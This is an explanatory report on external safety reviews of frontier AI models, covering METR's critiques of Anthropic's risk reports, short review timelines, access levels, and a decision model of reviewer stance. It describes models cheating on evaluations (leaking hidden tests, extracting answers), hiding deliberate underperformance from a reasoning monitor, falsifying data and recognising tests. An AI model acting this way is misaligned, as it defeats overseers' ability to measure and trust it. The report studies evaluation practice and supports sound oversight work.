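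An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, after Anthropic changed its report to address many of METR's points. In one significant disagreement, Anthropic thought a model would have to reason in writing to hide a bad motive, but METR thought it might learn in training to hide one without writing anything about it. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and, given the model's limited abilities, not a major danger. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

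METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in March on Anthropic's sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised them as tests, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so there might be more that nobody had found.

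METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of its evidence that the model was safe to release therefore came from the model's use after release.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's third review went further and found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion. A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, addressed the risk that a model able to replace human researchers might speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and AI research was a good early indicator for other fields.

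Anthropic had relied on tests to support the first of these claims, but Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of them that they could no longer rule much out. The company turned mainly to a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

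METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why that result was weak evidence. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand, and Anthropic could have reported the same result in either case. The survey therefore could not distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one, although Anthropic used it for that purpose. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

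Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted each of them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. That may well be true, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could catch answers that were mistakenly high but not ones that were mistakenly low. Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

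One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted this response with the others and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. The missing answer would not have changed the overall result much, but readers of the original report could not have known it was missing.

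METR had smaller complaints about the wording. The survey's title referred to AI Safety Level 4, the level above the one Anthropic had applied to Claude Opus 4, and its opening lines told employees that the company would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which might have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do. METR also doubted that people can accurately report how AI affects their own work, because of its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity.

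A perfect survey would still have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic did not explain why AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology or hacking. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence from several fields. Anthropic also treated full automation of AI research as the danger point. METR pointed out that AI progress could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while humans only chose the direction of the research.

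### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

METR rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from its own agreement with each claim. The table gives its ratings of the main steps.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not able, or very close to being able, to fully automate research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
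| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR agreed with the first and last claims but was uncertain about the step between them. It had other reasons to believe the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic gave METR additional private information, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how employees used it. METR found this helpful but still needed the outside evidence to accept that the risk was very low.

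The outside evidence was reasonable but limited. Anthropic's employees may use a model more intensively than the public does, so an absence of public reports is weaker evidence about what happens inside the company. The outside evidence was also unavailable on the day of the release. METR (2026) stated that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

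A review before release might therefore have ended differently, though not necessarily with a warning against release. METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and it might have received enough. Anthropic could still have improved its evidence in response before deciding whether to release the model.

METR's agreement that the risk was very low covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models. A company that read this as approval of its method might give employees the same survey about a more capable model, get the same reassuring answers, and wrongly conclude that the risk was still very low. METR's criticism of the argument is therefore more useful for decisions about later models than its agreement with the conclusion.

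METR's review took nine weeks. METR began on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. The first covered Anthropic's report as written, and the second anticipated corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but approved both versions without redactions, and METR published them on 8 May.

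The second version omitted only two of METR's criticisms. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and clarify that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's supporting software. These corrections would make the public record more accurate, but the survey would still offer no answer lower than 50%, and the gaps in the reasoning would remain. METR advised readers to use the first version.

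Opus 4.6 was in public use throughout METR's review, so the review could not inform the model's release. On 7 April, a month before the review came out, Anthropic had published a risk assessment of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR said its conclusions did not apply to that model.

### Reviews of the Mythos models

In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR had already worked with an early version of the model in March, but it was measuring capabilities. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) reported METR's estimate that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. This kind of measurement can support or undermine a claim in a safety argument,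 but someone still has to check what the developer infers from it.

Anthropic's next full risk report, published in August 2026, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. METR had agreed with "very low" in March. It had also warned that Anthropic's tests might be missing misbehaviour, and by August the company had learned of incidents that its monitoring had missed. The new report covered newer models and later events, so the higher estimate doesn't show that METR was wrong in March.

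Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic that the earliest of three such incidents occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to work with METR on an independent review, and the members asked the company to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

The August report also disclosed a lapse in biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the lapse lasted eleven months. METR's May review had covered only the section on automated research, not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even a reviewer who had read those sections closely might have missed the problem unless they asked whether the filters were on for every group of users.

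Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April to request an external review, but it had not requested one of the August report when the report appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time, and he examined the company's argument himself using the public text. Anthropic claimed that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from a model that was severely misaligned across a wide range of situations, even if nobody knew about the misalignment. Mowshowitz objected that a company is unlikely to have guarded against a problem it has failed to detect. He also doubted Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal a badly behaved model. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to check its past records.

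An outsider can find faults like these without the company's help because the reasoning is published, but checking the facts is harder. Mowshowitz acknowledged that many of Anthropic's supporting claims were difficult to evaluate from outside, and a reader of the public report could not have found the kind of training history that METR uncovered with its checklist.

A later review of Claude Mythos 5.1 had the same limitation. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the highly specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination* assessed this conclusion from public evidence and, like METR in May, accepted it but criticised the basis for it. Anthropic had relied heavily on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had given feedback on chemical weapons.

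The authors also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model in one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of one million tokens, the units of text a model processes. The authors estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They recommended giving the model a larger allowance or showing how its score changed as the allowance grew, but they could not be certain that the limit had affected the result without more information from Anthropic.

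Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The authors called this "highly concerning". At a minimum, they wanted an outside reviewer to see all the private data behind the finding, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio had already described such an arrangement in its report on a recent Anthropic risk report, and the authors wanted one for every major release.

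## How do limits on time and access affect a reviewer's verdict?

A clean report may mean that a model is safe, or that the reviewer lacked the time or access to find a problem. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a reviewer with time for only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification and could have honestly reported a clean result.

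Limits on time and access mostly weaken reassuring findings, which are the ones a developer relies on when it goes ahead with a release. They have less effect on findings that a safeguard fails. If a tester breaks a safeguard on the first afternoon, that finding holds even if the tester saw little else.

### How long reviewers get

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, although it did not say how long each of them had access. Recent reviews have been much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, gives the public figures up to April 2026. The table shows those from GPT-4.5 onwards and adds figures for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and NPR.

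| Model and release | Reviewer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each |
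| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |
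| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days, 2 of them with visible reasoning |

The figures cover only reviews with published lengths, and the reviewers ran different tests, so the figures are weak evidence that testing periods are shrinking. But none of these evaluations lasted 20 business days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least that long as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Under AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own field, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest, at three weeks, and METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release.

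SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio reduced the assessment's scope. It then received only four business days, spread over six calendar days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

A few days are enough to run tests that already exist. In four days, SecureBio measured how much biology Astra knew, how well it carried out biological tasks by itself and how readily it refused harmful requests. SecureBio also recorded the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria of a test of evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability, and it was still unclear whether the method would work in practice.

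Short deadlines do the most damage when a reviewer needs new tests, because these take longer to build. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second one two days later. It expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful than giving a hurried all-clear, because nobody could mistake it for evidence of safety.

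The UK institute had a similar difficulty when it studied whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring. It found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it could control what it wrote in its chain of thought. Both abilities could help a model hide misbehaviour. But the institute did not have time to finish testing Astra on longer tasks where the model acts on its own, so it made no claim about whether Astra would get past a monitor.

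### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations") comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations. NPR reports that several organisations have voluntarily adopted it. One of them, SecureBio, helped to write it.

SecureBio says it applies the standard by asking for two versions of the model, one as close as possible to what the public will get and one without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it used, how long it had them, and whether limits on time or access affected its judgement of the risk. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report.

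The other requirements concern independence and openness. The evaluator must choose its own methods, control the analysis, disclose conflicts of interest, and refuse any payment that depends on the results. It must also describe its tests in enough detail for readers to interpret the scores, but withhold information that could help someone do harm.

AEF-1 cannot make a developer give an evaluator enough time. SecureBio followed the standard and still received four of the 20 days. The standard did lead to the disclosure of this limit, so readers can take it into account when they interpret SecureBio's results. Without the disclosure, they might have assumed that the assessment was as thorough as SecureBio wanted.

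Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, and presumably also to tone down complaints about the deadline. Mandatory disclosure makes complaining a little easier, since an evaluator can present the complaint as a routine part of the report.

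*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, also asks evaluators who work inside companies to be transparent about the nature of their access, their methods and their findings.

### What each kind of access can support

Researchers often sort access into three levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines them by how much of the model an outsider can inspect. With black-box access, the reviewer sends the model requests and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal components. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development documents.

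These levels are useful for discussing security, but they do not closely match the claims a reviewer might want to check, so the table is organised by claim.

| What the reviewer has | What it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A public interface | A particular attack works, or the model shows a dangerous ability in ordinary use | What the model could do if it stopped refusing |
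| A version without safeguards | How much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model writes about deceiving people or about the test itself | Motives that the model does not write down |
| Earlier checkpoints | Whether a behaviour appeared, grew or faded during training | Why it changed, unless the reviewer also has training records |
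| Internal documents and staff | Claims about training methods, monitoring and the company's own use of the model | Anything the company does not know or does not disclose |

One of OpenAI's own biology tests shows why access to the version without safeguards matters. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. A reviewer using only the public product would know only that the model's real ability lay between those two scores, and so could not tell whether it was above or below the expert baseline. OpenAI used the higher figure as a precaution.

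As well as a version of Astra without safeguards, SecureBio received two configurations with them so that it could test the safeguards. In its tests, they refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones.

Extra access can also make a failure to find serious attacks more convincing. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra's safeguards through an interface that showed which layer of defence had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker would have to guess. None found an attack that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new attacks that got the model to help with hacking, and the company then added protections against them. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the criteria may have differed,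 but they suggest that outsiders can miss attacks that insiders find, even with extra access.

Visible reasoning is probably the most useful addition for studying deception, but it has become less reliable. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor reading its chain of thought. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance if the model attempted it. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. Still, a reviewer who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning learns less than they would have from an earlier model's.

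### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A reviewer can have good access and still not get a usable measurement. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. It still could not say with any confidence how capable the model was.

METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. To do this, it takes a set of software tasks and measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each one. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, since models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

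P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person would need, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. A horizon of 11 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person 11 hours. The model may take much more or less time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating complicated METR's evaluation. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

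METR then had to decide what to do with those runs. Each option gave a very different answer.

| How METR treats a run with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

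All three methods have a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as the skill the task was meant to measure. Leaving the run out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, and the resulting interval stretches from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. All three methods also assume that METR caught all the cheating.

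METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

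This approach is reasonable because deciding whether a model is below one high threshold takes much less precision than measuring its ability. But the verdict depended more on the developer's data and less on METR's own tests than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation. The approach would also work poorly for a model that broke with the trend.

METR was also somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and because OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use and told METR about them. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice worse behaviour, such as a model systematically seeking power. It gave some credit to OpenAI's practice of not penalising a model's reasoning during training.

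METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought testing before release could not settle whether they had, since a reviewer would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Models that recognise a test

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, fits the pattern METR had described. It misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests and was better at controlling its visible reasoning. It may simply be better aligned, as OpenAI believes, but it also often commented that it was being tested.

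Apollo found such comments in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6% at the highest setting. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a more natural comparison, but Apollo had never had access to that model's reasoning. The limit on access in an earlier review therefore made the Astra review less informative too.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior. It may sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, or, as O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

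*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and fell when they added it. Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, also described models searching for files with names like "grader.py" and working out what would satisfy the grader. If this holds generally, some models look good in tests partly because they detect that they are being tested.

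OpenAI has evidence that test recognition does not explain all of Astra's improvement. It replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. This is a good check, although it cannot identify cases where a model recognised the test and did not mention it.

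Apollo Research (2026) has asked for deeper access, including white-box access, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly argue that evaluators need to study a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Internal access would give a reviewer evidence other than the model's words and actions, which a model can adjust if it knows it is being tested.

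### Why the final checkpoint may be too late

If training rewarded a model for hiding bad behaviour, the final checkpoint may pass a reviewer's tests. The best evidence of the problem will then be in earlier checkpoints and training records.

Apollo Research therefore argues that outsiders should examine training runs. Its embedded assessment at OpenAI, which has a team of six and will last four months, is a first attempt. Zvi quotes the four claims it will assess, and most of them are about things that a test of the finished model could not establish:

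- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions. To check this, Apollo needs training data and records of changes to the training.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion. This is the claim closest to an ordinary evaluation, and Apollo can test it on checkpoints as well as on released models.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The evidence is in the company's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged.
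- Any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo has to examine both the models' reasoning and the monitors that read it.

OpenAI had no plans to release the research model mainly responsible for the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, so outsiders would never have received a final checkpoint of it.

UK AISI has proposed testing at intervals throughout a model's life. One test would come when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, even if this happens during training. Others would follow major changes after release, such as new tools, or outside research that lets users get more out of the model. This schedule would catch dangers that appear late as well as early, but developers would have to support reviewers almost continuously.

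Developers have fair reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had support from Google, list seven security risks of outside access, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the review ends. The access that is most informative to reviewers is often the most dangerous if it is leaked or stolen. A version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards would be valuable to a criminal, and a copy of the weights would be worth even more to a competitor or a hostile government.

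External reviews also take up the developer's staff time, which is hard to avoid. Someone has to prepare the checkpoints, explain the internal tools and answer questions, and the people who can do this are often the researchers trying to finish the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but does not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. Apollo Research accepts that outsiders cannot feasibly match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs, but argues that detecting scheming requires a different expertise, which one outside group can build up and use at several companies. This would be efficient only if such reviews became normal, since a group that works with a single developer cannot use what it learns at other companies.

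Confidentiality is easier to manage. A reviewer can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, although the public has to trust the reviewer's judgment of evidence it cannot see. Hurel and colleagues also recommend giving reviewers only the access each test requires and ending that access on a fixed date. These measures would protect a developer's secrets without necessarily shortening the review.

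Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses its value if the developer can see the questions in advance, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest to check whether a good result might come from having seen the test before.

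## In theory, should a reviewer be adversarial, agreeable or neutral?

Two reviewers with the same access and test results can write different reports. When the evidence is doubtful, an adversarial reviewer tends to issue a warning and an agreeable one tends to approve the model. Which reviewer helps the developer more depends mainly on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. A small calculation shows why, and economists' research on biased advice covers several things it leaves out.

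### A small decision model

Suppose a developer must release an AI model or hold it back, and believes there is a 10% chance it is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss of L, holding back a safe one causes a loss of D = 20, and correct decisions cause no loss. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are assumptions chosen to make the trade-off easy to see.

If q is the developer's probability that the model is unsafe, releasing it has an expected cost of qL and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − q)D. Releasing is the better choice when qL is smaller than (1 − q)D, which is the same as

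q < D / (L + D)

With L = 100, the developer should release the model if q is below 20/120, or 16.7%. With L = 500, the limit falls to 20/520, or 3.8%. Without a review, q stays at 10%, so the developer releases the model if L = 100, with an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, and holds it back if L = 500, with an expected loss of 0.90 × 20 = 18.

Now add a reviewer who gives either a warning or a clean report.

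| Reviewer stance | Chance of warning about an unsafe model | Chance of warning about a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 95% | 50% |
| Neutral | 80% | 20% |
| Agreeable | 40% | 2% |

These reviewers are about equally skilled and differ mostly in how much evidence they want before they warn. A standard measure of skill, d′, converts the two warning rates to positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them. It is 1.64 for the adversarial reviewer, 1.68 for the neutral one and 1.80 for the agreeable one.

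The developer uses Bayes' rule to revise its 10% estimate. After a warning from the neutral reviewer, the probability that the model is unsafe is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 30.8%

After a clean report, the probability that the model is unsafe is 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%. Whether L is 100 or 500, the developer should hold the model back after a warning and release it after a clean report. It will hold back a safe model 18% of the time and release an unsafe one 2% of the time. The expected loss is 0.18 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.6 with L = 100, and 0.18 × 20 + 0.02 × 500 = 13.6 with L = 500. The same steps give the other results.

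| Review | Chance of "unsafe" after a warning | Chance of "unsafe" after a clean report | Expected loss, L = 100 | Expected loss, L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | 18 |
| Adversarial | 17.4% | 1.1% | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 30.8% | 2.7% | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Agreeable | 69.0% | 6.4% | 6.36 | 18 |

With L = 100, the adversarial reviewer is of little use. It issues warnings for half of all safe models, and those false alarms alone add 9 to the expected loss. Its warning raises the probability that a model is unsafe to 17.4%, just above the 16.7% limit, so if it warned slightly more often, the developer would do better to ignore it. The agreeable reviewer misses most unsafe models but almost never delays a safe one, and it does nearly as well as the neutral reviewer.

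The order changes with L = 500. Without a review, the developer would now hold the model back, so a review helps only if a clean report can justify a release. The agreeable reviewer's clean report leaves a 6.4% chance that the model is unsafe, which is above the 3.8% limit. Its warning changes nothing, because the developer would have held the model back anyway. The expected loss therefore stays at 18. Clean reports from the neutral and adversarial reviewers can both justify a release, but the neutral reviewer misses four times as many unsafe models as the adversarial one, and each miss now adds a loss of 500.

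Solving for the values of L at which one reviewer overtakes another gives these ranges.

| Cost of releasing an unsafe model (L) | Best reviewer |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | None, because the developer should release the model whatever the report |
| 9 to 81 | Agreeable |
| 81 to 360 | Neutral |
| 360 to 1,800 | Adversarial |
| Above 1,800 | None, because the developer should hold the model back whatever the report |

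Above L = 720, even the neutral reviewer's clean report leaves too much risk, and only the adversarial reviewer's can justify a release. These limits also depend on the developer's starting estimate that 10% of its models are unsafe. If that estimate were 2%, the adversarial reviewer would not become more useful than the neutral one until L reached 1,960.

A developer might therefore reasonably want reviewers with different stances for different dangers. An adversarial reviewer suits a danger such as help with biological weapons, where a single miss could be catastrophic. A neutral or even agreeable reviewer may be enough for a fault that does little harm and that the developer can fix soon after release.

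L may also differ for the developer and the public. If a miss would mean a loss of 100 for the company but 500 for everyone together, the company would choose a neutral reviewer, while the public would be better off with a critic.

### Checking the critic's warnings

A developer could send each of the adversarial reviewer's warnings to a neutral reviewer and hold the model back only if both warn. If the two make errors independently, they both warn about 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of unsafe models and 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% of safe ones. With L = 100, the expected loss is

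0.90 × 0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 0.24 × 100 = 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2

This is better than any of the reviewers could do alone, because the check removes most of the critic's false alarms.

With L = 500, having the neutral reviewer check the critic's warnings doesn't help. When the neutral reviewer disagrees with a warning, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 5.0%, still above the 3.8% limit, so the developer should hold the model back anyway. Releasing the model in these cases would raise the expected loss from 11.5 to 13.8. If the neutral reviewer also checked the critic's clean reports, the loss would fall slightly, to 11.3.

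This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the neutral reviewer warns only about models that the critic has also warned about, because both rely on the same tests and the critic is quicker to worry. With L = 100, the expected loss is then 5.6, the same as with the neutral reviewer alone, so the critic adds nothing. This could easily happen with two reviewers of an AI model if they both test the same checkpoint for a few days and the model can distinguish both sets of tests from ordinary use.

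### Why biased advice can be useful

The idea that a decision maker may want a biased adviser goes back to the political scientist Randall Calvert, who in 1985 studied how a rational person uses imperfect advice. Calvert showed that, under certain conditions, such a person should practise "selective exposure", seeking out sources that favour the option they already prefer. This holds even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no value beyond informing the decision.

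Advice is useful only when it can change a decision. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) relays Calvert's point that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. In the decision model, a warning from the agreeable reviewer raises the probability that the AI system is unsafe from 10% to 69%, while a warning from the neutral reviewer raises it to only 31%. Similarly, approval is most convincing when it comes from an adversarial reviewer.

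This also explains the order of the ranges in the table. When L is small, the developer leans towards release, and so does its best reviewer. When L is large, the developer leans towards holding the model back, so the adversarial reviewer shares its view. A reviewer can therefore be adversarial towards the AI model without opposing the developer.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) turned Calvert's idea into a game between a policy maker and an adviser. The benefit of a project is p + ε, where p is the policy maker's own leaning and ε is an uncertain amount between −t and t that only the adviser knows. An adviser with leaning a recommends the project whenever a + ε is positive. The policy maker does best with an adviser who has the same leaning (a = p).

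When p = 2 and t = 10, an adviser with the same leaning gives the policy maker an average benefit of 3.6. An adviser with no leaning gives 3.5, so a small mismatch reduces the benefit only slightly. An adviser with a leaning of −6 objects so often that the benefit drops to 2, which is what the policy maker would get without any advice. The policy maker should ignore objections from an adviser who is even more hostile than that.

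The best choice of reviewer changes if somebody else has to approve the project. Letterie and Swank add a parliament that is more sceptical than the policy maker. The policy maker may then do better with an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, because that adviser's recommendation is more persuasive. Similarly, an AI company that wants to reassure a sceptical public may choose a tougher reviewer than it would if it only wanted information for itself.

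An adviser with opposing views is sometimes better than a like-minded one, even in theory. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, compare two sources that tell the truth when they know it and otherwise report whatever they favour. In their model, a rational person should consult the source that supports their existing belief unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable. All these results also require the decision maker to know which way the adviser leans.

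### Opinions the developer can't check

In the decision model, each reviewer warns at fixed rates and does not try to manipulate the developer, but a reviewer who cares about the outcome might exaggerate. The damage depends on the kind of evidence, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most economic theories of communication by the kind they assume. Some assume verifiable information, which people can withhold but not falsify and which economists often call hard evidence. Others assume that people can claim anything without penalty, so their claims are soft evidence. An attack that the developer can rerun is hard evidence, while a reviewer's feeling that a model is untrustworthy is soft.

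The main result for soft evidence is from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows a number exactly, and the decision maker wants to know it but has somewhat different interests. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem was right.

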